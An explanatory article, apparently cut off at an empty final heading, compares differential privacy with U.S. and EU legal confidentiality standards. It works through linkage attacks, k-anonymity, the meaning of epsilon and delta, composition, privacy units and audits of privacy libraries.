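# When a formal privacy guarantee satisfies a legal confidentiality standard

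## What the law asks and what a formal guarantee says

A legal confidentiality standard is a rule in a statute, regulation or official guidance that determines when an organisation may not reveal data about people or firms, or when data are exempt from such limits. A formal privacy guarantee is a proved mathematical limit on what a computation's output can reveal, whatever an attacker does within the stated assumptions. The best-known example is differential privacy, which Google, Apple, Uber and the U.S. Census Bureau had all used by 2018 (Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues, 2018, *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*). Most of the legal standards grew out of the older practice of de-identification, which alters data so that nobody can tie the records to people. The law regulates data that identify a person and largely does not regulate other data, so an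 organisation can store, share and sell non-identifying data far more cheaply (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*).

Suppose a statistical agency collects answers from every household in a county and publishes a table of residents by age, sex and city block. Its program adds a small random amount to every count, and the agency proves that the program is differentially private with ε (epsilon, the number that sets the strength of the protection) equal to 1. This means that adding, removing or changing one person's answers alters the probability of any particular table by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If a resident sues, the judge has to apply a statute that doesn't mention probabilities and forbids publications from which somebody can identify a person's data. The agency must then explain why its proof shows that the table complies with the statute.

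The case is hypothetical for the Census Bureau at present because a Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (June 2026), bars noise infusion from the Bureau's products. Noise infusion protects statistics through random changes. Schools, hospitals and companies can face the same question under other laws.

### The wording of four standards

Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which governs census data, prohibits any publication that would let a reader identify the data supplied by "any particular establishment or individual". It protects firms as well as people and has no qualifying word such as "reasonable" or "small".

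The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers American school records. Its regulations define personally identifiable information in *What definitions apply to these regulations?*, available in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The definition starts with names and addresses and also includes any information that, alone or in combination, would let a "reasonable person in the school community" without personal knowledge of the circumstances "identify the student with reasonable certainty".

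The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) provides two ways to de-identify health data. The first, set out in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, requires a qualified expert to determine that "the risk is very small that the information could be used" by an "anticipated recipient" to identify a patient.

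The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under *Recital 26*, deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". Singling out means distinguishing one person from all others in a dataset, with or without a name. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the regulation's binding articles. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's joint body of data protection regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. Under the draft, the likelihood of identification does not have to be zero for data to count as anonymous, but it must be insignificant in reality. The definition of personal data has also been under discussion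 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from open standards. A bright-line rule fixes in advance the facts that decide a case, as a speed limit does. An open standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, states the aim and leaves its application to judgement. The four passages above are all open standards. Even the census statute, which sounds absolute, does not define what it means to identify data.

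HIPAA offers a bright-line rule as an alternative to its open standard. The holder of health data removes eighteen kinds of identifier, from names and telephone numbers to fingerprints. The holder may shorten a ZIP code to three digits instead of deleting it, provided that more than 20,000 people live in the area with those digits, and must put all ages above 89 into one group. The rule still requires some judgement. The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and the holder must have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. In Rijo's example, a rural clinic holds the only local case of a rare condition, so removing all eighteen items would not be enough.

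A proof of differential privacy does little to help an organisation that relies on the list. A file of exact patient records can pass without such a proof once the listed items are removed. Those items include geographic units smaller than a state, so on a literal reading a table of noisy patient counts by county would fail, however small its ε, and its publisher would have to take the expert route.

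Open standards leave more room for a proof but do not specify what it must establish. Nissim and Wood (2018), in *Is privacy privacy?*, note that regulators have declined to say whether any particular set of methods satisfies FERPA. Schools have to decide based on the dataset, the other data that may be available and the context. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues accept that this flexibility lets organisations adapt as practice improves. Without clear thresholds, though, it often leads to improvised procedures and can discourage the use of technologies that need an unambiguous requirement to meet.

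### The linkage attack

The threat behind much of this legislation is easiest to describe with a few technical terms. A release is anything that the holder of the data hands over or publishes: a file of individual records, a table of totals, answers to queries or a trained AI model. An attacker is anyone who uses a release to learn about the people behind it, including someone who does so by accident. A record is all the information in the data that the holder knows to relate to one person, which is how the EDPB uses the word, so a single record may fill several rows of a table. (The FERPA regulation has a much looser definition and applies the word to any recorded information.)

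Direct identifiers are fields in a record that can each identify a person on their own, such as a name, an email address or a social security number. Quasi-identifiers, such as postcode, date of birth and sex, do not identify anyone by themselves, but an attacker can combine them to narrow down whom the record describes.

A linkage attack matches a released dataset to a second source using the fields they share. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives the standard example. The Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts bought health insurance for state employees and held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. The commission believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

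Sweeney then bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the last three fields also appeared in the medical data. An attacker with both files can search the medical data for a voter's ZIP code, birth date and sex and, if only one person matches, attach the voter's name to that person's diagnoses, procedures and medications. Sweeney's example was William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, who lived in Cambridge and whose records were in the medical data. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and he was the only one of those men in his five-digit ZIP code.

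Many other people were exposed in the same way. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that 87% of the U.S. population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique in their combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. Rijo reports that Philippe Golle, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, later repeated the analysis and found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain why his 1990 figure was lower than Sweeney's.

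Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, accepts that the Weld case had a profound effect on the HIPAA rule but questions how much the voter list established. His main objection, according to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, is that such lists are incomplete and usually miss about 30% of the people in an area. If one unregistered man in Weld's ZIP code had the same birth date, the medical record could have belonged to either of them, and the voter list would not have shown this.

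This is a good objection to treating a unique match as certain, but it is weaker evidence that the release was safe, because an attacker may accept a probable match or confirm it from another source. The legal consequence depends on the law's wording. A probable match might fall short of FERPA's "reasonable certainty", while the census statute does not specify how confident the attacker has to be.

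### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defence. A table is k-anonymous if each record shares its combination of quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. The holder can achieve this by making values coarser or leaving some out. Sweeney's example has eleven rows and k = 2. It reduces birth dates to years and ZIP codes to their first four digits, so that every combination of race, birth year, sex and shortened ZIP code appears in two or three rows. An attacker with a voter list can trace a neighbour to one of these groups of rows but cannot tell which row is the neighbour's.

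A k-anonymous table can reveal a person's diagnosis even if an attacker can't tell which row is theirs. In the example table, both rows for black women born in 1965 list hypertension, and both rows for white men born in 1967 list chest pain. Anyone who knows that a particular woman belongs to the first group learns that she has hypertension.

k-anonymity also depends on an assumption about what the attacker knows. The holder has to choose the quasi-identifiers, which means predicting which fields will turn up in other sources. Sweeney makes this assumption openly and concedes that a holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. If the holder overlooks a field, the released data may be less anonymous than intended.

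### A property of the computation

k-anonymity is a property of the released table, so anyone can check it by counting rows once the quasi-identifiers are fixed. Nobody can verify differential privacy by inspecting the release, because it is a property of the program that produced it. For example, one program might print the exact number of people in a town who have a certain disease, while another adds a random number to the count first. Both may print 42, but only the second can be differentially private. The guarantee limits how much the probabilities of all possible outputs would change if one person's data were different, and a single output doesn't reveal those probabilities.

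Most confidentiality laws focus on the output or its recipient. Section 9 of Title 13 is about a publication, and the HIPAA expert considers an anticipated recipient. Under FERPA, information also becomes personally identifiable when the school reasonably believes the requester knows which student the record concerns, so whether a page is safe to release can depend on who requests it.

The EDPB's draft gives the most weight to the recipient's circumstances. In one of its examples, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them form a team with a combined salary of €480,000. A reader with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. When the assessment accounts for each reader's means, the published total fails the EDPB's inference test only for readers who can obtain the internal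 report.

A proof of differential privacy makes part of this inquiry unnecessary, because the guarantee holds whatever other information the attacker has. The agency does not need to guess which databases will exist in ten years, and Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues point out that the protection extends to attacks that nobody has yet devised. But the judge may want to know about one particular table. Suppose the random amount added to the count for a block with a single resident happens to be zero. The agency has then published a true figure about one person, even though its program is still differentially private. The agency's best answer is that no reader can tell from the table that the figure is exact. Whether a court accepts that answer depends on whether the statute restricts the printed number or what a reader can learn from it.

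Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation may need to show that a conclusion about a person does not rely on that person's data. If it cannot trace how someone reached the conclusion, it may compare two outputs of the anonymisation process, one from the full dataset and one from a copy without the person's records. If the conclusion follows equally well from both, it comes from knowledge about the population at large. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison, but applies it to every person who might be in the data and every possible output.

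### Four questions for both sides

A proof and a legal standard become comparable once each has an answer to the same four questions:

1. What is judged: the computation, its output, or the output in the hands of a certain recipient?
2. Who is the attacker, and what does the attacker already know?
3. What counts as failure?
4. How much risk is tolerable?

The table gives the answers in the wording of the four laws, with differential privacy in the last row. The privacy unit in that row is whatever the guarantee treats as one contribution, such as all of one person's data.

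| | What is judged | Attacker and knowledge | Failure | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data (Title 13, section 9) | A publication | Not specified | Data from a particular person or firm can be identified | Not specified |
| School records (FERPA, general clause) | Information, alone or in combination | A reasonable person in the school community without personal knowledge of the circumstances | The student is identified | Less than "reasonable certainty" |
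| Health data (HIPAA, expert route) | Information, alone or with other reasonably available information | An anticipated recipient | A patient is identified | "Very small" |
| Personal data (GDPR, Recital 26) | Information, in light of the means of identifying someone | The controller (the organisation in charge of the data) or another person, using means reasonably likely to be used | A person is identified, directly or indirectly | "Insignificant", in the EDPB's draft |
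| Differential privacy | The computation | Anyone, with any outside knowledge | Changing one privacy unit shifts the probability of some output by more than the set factor | Set by ε |

The agency has a strong answer to the second question because its theorem covers attackers who know far more than FERPA's reasonable person or HIPAA's anticipated recipient. A judge therefore does not have to decide exactly how much those people know.

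The third question is harder for the agency because the laws concern identifying someone, while the theorem limits how far one person's data can influence the output. Someone has to argue that limited influence means a low chance of identification. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues add that the law offers little guidance on releases of aggregate data, partial leaks or uncertain inferences, the cases where such an argument matters most.

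The answers to the fourth question measure different things. "Reasonable certainty" describes how sure an attacker can be about a particular student. "Very small" describes the chance that a recipient could use the information to identify a patient, and the Network for Public Health Law (2020) confirms that no uniform standard defines it. ε limits a ratio between two probabilities, so it describes either kind of risk only after someone has specified what the attacker could have achieved without the release. The census statute mentions no tolerated risk. If a court took this to mean that a publication may add no risk, a proof with any ε above zero would fall short. With ε equal to zero, the published table could not depend on anyone's answers, so it would be useless as a statistic.

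## What differential privacy promises

The agency in the county example has proved that its program is differentially private with ε equal to 1. To explain to a judge what this means for any one resident, the agency needs the exact definition, which has a second parameter, δ (delta).

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one privacy unit, which for now is one person's data. A program M that makes random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

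Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the program's random choices, while the data stay fixed. S could be the set of all tables that show more than 40 residents on a certain block. If Alice lives in the county, the chance of getting such a table with her data is at most e^ε times the chance without her data, plus δ. Either dataset can be D, so the limit also holds with the two chances swapped. Researchers call the guarantee pure when δ is zero and approximate when δ is positive.

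δ allows for rare outputs that break the ratio, and even a small δ can be too large. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, consider a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record in full. Changing Alice's data affects the output only if the program picks her, which has probability 1/n, so the program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. By their analysis, the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/n. For ε = 0.1 and 100,000 people, that is one in ten million.

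In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) say it is incorrect to describe δ as the probability that the pure guarantee fails, as people sometimes do. In their example, employees answer yes or no when asked whether their manager supports them, and the manager sees noisy totals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Before seeing them, the manager thinks it 50% likely that a certain employee answered no. Under the pure guarantee, the manager's belief would always stay between about 48% and 52%. With δ added, Kazan and colleagues can promise that range with a probability of at least 99%, far less than the 99.99999% that the common description would suggest.

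### Two small programs

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is the easiest case to check by hand. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted's blog post for newcomers, describes a version in which a researcher asks people whether they have used illegal drugs in the past week. Each participant secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

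The first coin makes half the participants answer truthfully, and another quarter give the true answer by chance, so each answer is true with probability 3/4. A drug user says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The survey can still estimate drug use in the group as a whole. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those yeses came from the roughly 500 people who answered at random. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 who were told to answer truthfully, so the estimated rate of drug use is 30%.

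The same method shows how little protection a large ε can give. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) calculates that ε = 8 corresponds to a survey in which each answer is truthful 99.97% of the time.

A statistical agency usually has the true answers already and adds the randomness to its totals. For a count, the standard method draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is 1/ε. Suppose 42 people on a block, including Alice, have a certain disease. The probability of publishing a value near x is proportional to e^(−ε|x − 42|) with her data and to e^(−ε|x − 41|) without it. The two distances differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities never exceeds e^ε. With ε = 1, the published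 count falls within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the margin is 30, which hardly matters for a county but makes the figure for a single block almost useless.

Other statistics need noise in proportion to their sensitivity, the most that one privacy unit can change the result. In the EDPB's salary example, a reader could subtract the team's total from the company's and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. A differentially private program would cap each salary, say at €200,000, then add noise with an average size of €200,000 for ε = 1. The same subtraction would give €70,000 plus or minus an error usually larger than the salary. Noise of this size would make the total for six engineers useless but would barely affect a total for 10,000.

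### From ε to an attacker's belief

A judge will probably care less about ratios of output probabilities than about how sure somebody could become about Alice. Bayes' rule connects the two. The attacker's prior is the probability they give to a statement about Alice before seeing the release, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The odds are the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Seeing an output multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of its probabilities in the two cases. Pure differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so the odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior of p can therefore rise to at most

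p × e^ε / (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest belief from a 50% prior | Highest belief from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Kazan and colleagues prove the converse, that a program is differentially private with that ε if it stays within these limits, upwards and downwards, for every dataset, person and prior. They also derive a limit on how far any attacker's belief can move, whatever the prior. This limit is about 24 percentage points when ε = 1 and about 64 when ε = 3.

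To say how certain an attacker might become, an agency still needs some idea of the prior, which is what the attacker believes before a release. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, advise policymakers to estimate what attackers are likely to believe at that point. Health insurers, for example, may already have bought estimates from data brokers. Estimating the prior does not settle how much certainty a given law would accept.

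The table assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data and is unsure only whether Alice's record is in the dataset. An attacker who knows less may change their beliefs about her by more than the table allows, because they also learn from a release about people in general, including people who are not in the data. Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare what an attacker concludes about Alice with what the same attacker would conclude if the program had run without her data. They show that the two conclusions are almost the same, whatever outside information the attacker has.

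### Ceilings and typical leakage

The figures in the table are worst-case limits, but an attacker who knows the disease status of everyone on the block except Alice can reach them quite easily. The attacker knows that the true count is either 41 or 42. A printed value of 42 or more raises the odds that it is 42 by the full factor, and a value of 41 or less lowers them by the same factor. With ε = 1, the printed value falls in one of these two ranges about two times in three.

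Real attackers rarely know so much. If the attacker knows the number of other patients only to within about five, a published count of 42 is almost equally likely under both possibilities, so it barely changes the attacker's estimate of which is true. Cummings and Sarathy (2024) note in *Centering Policy and Practice* that people involved in deployments have objected, for this reason, that the worst case does not match the risks they see.

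Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, agree that many organisations use values of ε for which the formal limit guarantees almost no protection, while the best known attacks fail once the attacker lacks some of the knowledge that the limit assumes. Because better attacks could change this, they prove an upper bound on an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, such as a password or a diagnosis. For a single guess under pure differential privacy, the bound is the same formula as above, with p as the chance that the guess would have been right without the release.

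The ε needed to protect a secret depends heavily on how easy the secret is to guess. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest ε that would keep an attacker from closing more than 5% of the gap between their prior and certainty. It was 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for the most predictable name in a set of emails, and 0.25 for the most popular nine-digit password. An organisation that tests its system with random numbers could conclude that a large ε is safe and leave its most guessable secrets exposed.

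### Composition: losses add up

If the agency publishes two tables about the same people, each with independent noise and ε = 1, the pair is differentially private with ε = 2. The probability of any pair of tables is the product of the two separate probabilities. Alice's data can change each probability by a factor of at most e, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e². The values of ε add in this way for any number of releases, and so do the values of δ.

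The ε values of separate releases add up, which is awkward for a legal standard that judges one release at a time. Ten yearly tables with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 10. Any one of them could raise a 50% suspicion to at most 73%, but all ten together could raise it to as much as 99.995%. Section 9 of Title 13 applies to "any publication" and does not mention a running total. FERPA and the HIPAA expert route both refer to information in combination with other information, so a lawyer could more easily argue under them that earlier releases count.

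Simple addition can overstate the total privacy loss because the losses from different releases partly cancel out. Under advanced composition, a hundred releases with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of about 6.3 instead of 10, in exchange for a δ of one in a million. When counts cover different people, their ε values don't have to be added. If every resident lives on exactly one block, the agency can publish a count for each block and the whole set has the same ε as a single count, provided that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one resident.

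k-anonymity has no comparable rule. Imagine that two hospitals each publish a k-anonymous table and that one woman has been a patient at both. The first table places her in a group whose members have asthma or diabetes, and the second in a group whose members have diabetes or epilepsy. Anyone who knows that she attended both hospitals for the same condition learns that she has diabetes, although each table meets the standard.

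### Later processing and outside data

Once a table is published, nobody can weaken the guarantee without going back to the original data. A recipient may round the figures or merge them with a voter list, and the same ε still applies. An agency can therefore argue that it doesn't have to track who receives a table or what they do with it.

The property also determines which corrections the agency can make. Noisy counts are sometimes negative, and the agency can replace every negative number with zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the program needs only the noisy table to do it. If staff checked the confidential answers to decide which figures looked wrong, the original proof would no longer cover the result. The property also covers only what the agency itself releases. If a hospital leaks Alice's diagnosis, the theorem about the county table remains true but does not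 protect her from that leak.

### The privacy unit

An ε has no meaning until whoever reports it states the unit it protects. Kazan and colleagues report that the unit in real deployments is often one user or one user per day. Suppose a clinic treats each visit as a record and proves ε = 1 for records. Removing a patient with ten visits means removing ten records, and each removal can change the probability of an output by a factor of e. The patient therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 10. By this property, called group privacy, ε is k times as large for k records. δ can grow even faster, and could increase almost 13,000-fold in this example.

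The health privacy rule protects the patient, so the clinic has to convert its figure to a per-patient one before it can rely on the proof. Similarly, a guarantee of ε = 1 per user per day allows a total of ε = 365 over a year for someone who uses the service daily. Apple treats one person's data from different days as independent, an approach that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call severely flawed. The census statute also protects firms, so a guarantee for each worker is not enough. If that guarantee is ε = 1 and a firm has 50 workers in the data, the guarantee for the firm is only ε = 50.

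The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In some proofs, neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one person. In others, one person's data is replaced with someone else's, which keeps the dataset's size fixed. Under the second definition, the total number of people is treated as public, and the program may print it exactly. For a register of addiction patients this could be a serious gap, since someone who knows who all the other patients are could tell from the total whether Alice is among them.

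### From the proof to the program

NIST, the U.S. standards institute, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) to help organisations assess vendors' promises. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software will make re-identification impossible. A correct proof of differential privacy applies only to the algorithm on paper. It assumes that the programmer has calculated the sensitivity correctly, that the random numbers are unpredictable and follow the right distribution, and that the software counts every use of the data towards ε. It usually also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

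These assumptions often fail. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Its tool runs a program on one dataset and records the noisy results, then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and forces it to reuse those results. If any other step changes, private data have reached a part of the program that should not depend on them. The tool also checks whether the values that go into each noise step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

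The mistakes were mostly ordinary programming errors. A function in SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from the data but then computed its result from the original data. The MOSTLY AI engine could run two noisy calculations on the same column, each using ε of the privacy budget, but count only one. One setting in Synthcity reduced the noise to zero. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other libraries, including OpenDP, but they stress that this does not prove the libraries are correct.

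Auditors who can't inspect the code can attack the program instead. They choose two neighbouring datasets, run the program many times on each, and apply a rule that guesses from the output which dataset went in. Differential privacy limits how well any such rule can do. If the rule correctly announces that Alice is present in a share TPR of the runs with her data, and wrongly does so in a share FPR of the runs without it, then TPR can be at most e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

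ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a rule identifies Alice as present in 60% of the runs with her data and 10% of the runs without it, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. If the vendor promised ε = 1, the promise is false. The auditor sees only a limited number of runs, so the calculation uses cautious estimates of both rates. Accordingly, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that produces a lower bound on ε with a stated level of confidence.

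*Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) applied this method to PrivDPR, a program that publishes artificial versions of social networks. PrivDPR's developers claimed ε = 0.1 for all the connections of one member, and the program had preserved useful detail far better than its competitors. D'Silva and colleagues ran it on two real and four artificial networks, with and without all the connections of the most connected member, and compared the outputs. In all six cases, the number of connections in the output was enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the true ε was higher than claimed.

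The choice of what to measure made a large difference. On one of the real networks, the audit would have missed the violation if it had looked only at the highest number of connections that any member had. An audit can refute a guarantee but never certify one, because the definition covers every pair of neighbours and every set of outputs. A single counterexample disproves the claim, but a failed attack rules out a violation only for the combination the auditor tried. A refutation is also limited as legal evidence, because it shows that the formal guarantee fails but not that anyone could identify a member of the network.

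*UniAud* (2025) explains that the number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can establish, even if the auditor guesses right every time. With 200 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, the maximum is about 3.6. Such an audit could not refute a claim of ε = 4 even if the program printed Alice's full record on every run.

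## Which harms each side counts

A program can satisfy its privacy guarantee and still publish a table that causes Alice to lose her health insurance. Whether the table breaches confidentiality depends on which harms the rule covers, and statutes and theorems often cover different harms.

### Dalenius's aim

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a very broad test for disclosure. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) attributes to him and later statisticians the definition that a release discloses something if it lets someone determine a record more accurately than they could without it. Under this definition, a release avoids disclosure only if nobody can learn anything new about anyone from it.

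The test covers every kind of harm. It counts only what readers could not have learned elsewhere. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* points out that statisticians are therefore not responsible for secrets that people post online themselves. But the test is far too strict, because any useful statistic changes beliefs about individuals. Dwork imagines a reader who thinks that everyone has two left feet. A database that corrects this mistake changes the reader's beliefs about every person in it, yet it doesn't seem to harm anyone's privacy.

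Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful release can meet Dalenius's aim in general. In their example, exact height is sensitive. An attacker knows only that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which on its own reveals little. Once a database gives the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker can work out Gross's height.

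The proof replaces this lucky hint with a coded one. Suppose ten diagnoses are numbered 0 to 9, Alice's is 7, and the last digit of a figure in a forthcoming table will be 4. Somebody who knows both facts adds 7 and 4 and passes on the last digit of the sum, which is 1. If nobody can predict that digit in the table, the hint alone fits all ten diagnoses equally well. A reader who also has the table can work out that Alice's number is 7, because no other diagnosis number gives a last digit of 1 when added to 4. Adding noise to the table does not prevent this, because the hint can use a code that tolerates errors as long as the published figures stay reasonably close to the truth.

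This attack needs an accomplice who already knows the secret, and Dwork and Naor accept that such an attacker is arguably contrived. A judge applying FERPA's "reasonable person" test could ignore this attack. The theorem still rules out any promise that a useful release will never harm anyone, regardless of what its readers know.

Cryptographers had been able to achieve a very similar goal for secret messages because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. But every reader of a statistical table, including the attacker, is meant to learn something from it.

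### The relative promise

Leaving Gross out of the data would not have protected her, because her height is revealed either way. Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry therefore replaced the absolute promise with the relative one in differential privacy, which compares outcomes with and without a person's data. Dwork and Naor write that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the person's data will not cause it.

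The blog post *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) treats the change as a question of liability. It describes a hypothetical charity whose published averages, combined with a leak from another source, reveal the size of a donation. The donor could sue the leaker, but it is hard to see what the charity should have done differently, since its figures would have been almost the same without that donor.

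This reasoning depends on three kinds of disclosure that statisticians usually distinguish. Identity disclosure means tying a record to a person, as Sweeney did with Governor Weld's medical data. Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a person from the released data, with or without finding the record, as in the k-anonymous table where both black women born in 1965 had hypertension. Statistical inference means applying a general pattern, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer, to a person.

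Attribute disclosure and statistical inference can look alike because both lead someone to believe something about Alice. Differential privacy distinguishes them by whether the conclusion depends on her data. The table would no longer show that two out of two women had hypertension if one woman's record were removed, but a large study would still link smoking to cancer without any one smoker. The guarantee limits identity and attribute disclosure as far as they depend on one person's record, and it permits inference from general patterns. Most of the American wording concerns identification, while the EDPB's draft also has a test for inference.

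### The smoker

Suppose a smoker takes no part in a study of 10,000 other people. The study links smoking to lung cancer, and his insurer, which knows that he smokes, raises his premium. This is a disclosure under Dalenius's test because the insurer can now estimate his health more accurately. It does not violate differential privacy, since his data had no influence on the study.

The conclusion barely changes if he did take part. If ε is 0.1 and the chance of a result that raises his premium was 50% without his data, the chance with his data is between about 45% and 55%. In a study of this size, one participant's data would usually change the chance by far less.

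The study's publisher probably also complies with the four laws. Section 9 of Title 13 protects data that a person furnished, and the smoker furnished none. A general finding about smokers does not identify him as a patient or a student. Under the GDPR, the finding is not information about him, although his premium and the insurer's file on him are personal data. His loss is real, but insurance law governs it. The U.S. Affordable Care Act lets health insurers in the individual and small-group markets charge tobacco users up to 50% more.

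### A confident but false conclusion

Suppose Alice is the only resident of her block and does not have a certain disease. The agency adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to the block's true count of zero cases, rounds the result and publishes a 1. A neighbour who ignores the noise concludes that Alice has the disease.

The guarantee still holds. The program prints a 1 about 39% of the time if Alice is ill and about 19% of the time if she is not. A reader who thought there was a 1% chance that Alice was ill should raise that estimate only to about 2% after seeing a 1. Differential privacy limits what a reader is justified in believing, but it does not prevent the neighbour from mistakenly believing more.

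On a literal reading, the neighbour has not identified any data that Alice furnished either, because she answered no. The same goes for a false match between a medical record and a voter list. Confidentiality law may thus offer little help to someone harmed by a false belief, but other law can. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a credit reporting company that had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The company marked 8,185 class members as potential matches and sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court held that those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm resembling defamation, but that the others had not, because the misleading alerts about them had stayed in the company's files.

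Alice would have a harder case because TransUnion sent businesses an alert about a named person, while the agency published a count and could state in the same table how large the error might be.

### A fact that is already public

Suppose Alice has announced her illness in a newspaper. Dalenius's test would permit a table that reveals it, since readers could already find out. A differentially private program adds the same noise to public facts as to secret ones, because the definition does not distinguish between them. This makes the results somewhat less accurate, but the agency does not have to decide which facts are already public.

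Laws differ on whether they protect information that is already public. The American tort of intrusion upon seclusion, which covers offensive intrusions into a person's private affairs, does not apply to someone who examines a public record. Section 9 has no exception for answers that are available elsewhere, and the GDPR has no general exemption for public facts. A hospital may not publish Alice's file just because a newspaper has written about her. On this point, the formal guarantee is closer to Section 9 and the GDPR than to the tort.

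### A secret shared by a small group

Six relatives live on one block, and a reader knows that either all of them have a hereditary disease or none do, and considers the two equally likely. The agency publishes a count of cases with ε = 1 for each person. If all six are ill, the published figure is 6 or more half the time, and the reader's belief that they are ill then rises to about 99.8%, far above the 73% limit that applies when the reader already knows everyone else's data.

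The guarantee still holds for each relative. If the agency had left Alice out, the other five relatives' answers could have raised the reader's confidence to about 99.3%, so her answer made little difference. Dwork and Naor accept this result. They expect the protection to weaken as a group grows, because statistics are supposed to describe large groups.

A court might be more concerned about a family of six, because the reader now practically knows every answer the relatives gave about the disease, and section 9 protects the data of "any particular" individual. HIPAA's expert could find the case harder, since the reader has learned a diagnosis without picking out a record. The agency can reduce the problem by making the household the privacy unit. With ε = 1 for all six together, the reader's belief could rise only to 73%, but the agency would have to add six times as much noise.

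### Use inside a firm

A consulting firm might use one client's production costs to advise a rival on prices without ever showing the rival the figures. The client may have a claim even though the firm published nothing, because U.S. trade secret law covers unauthorised use as well as disclosure. Lawyers' professional rules similarly restrict using a client's confidences against the client. Differential privacy does not apply to a consultant who simply reads the file, because nobody ran a computation with a guarantee.

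Suppose instead that the firm combines the costs of 1,000 clients in a pricing model with ε = 1 for each client. The theorem then limits how much any one client's figures can have affected the advice. This would help the firm argue that it caused little damage, but the firm would still lack the client's consent.

*Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* (Clark, 2023) examines industry-wide statistics as a case where the method may fit less well. If an industry has five firms and one of them earns most of the revenue, noise large enough to hide that firm's revenue will also obscure the industry's total.

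### Unlawful access by insiders

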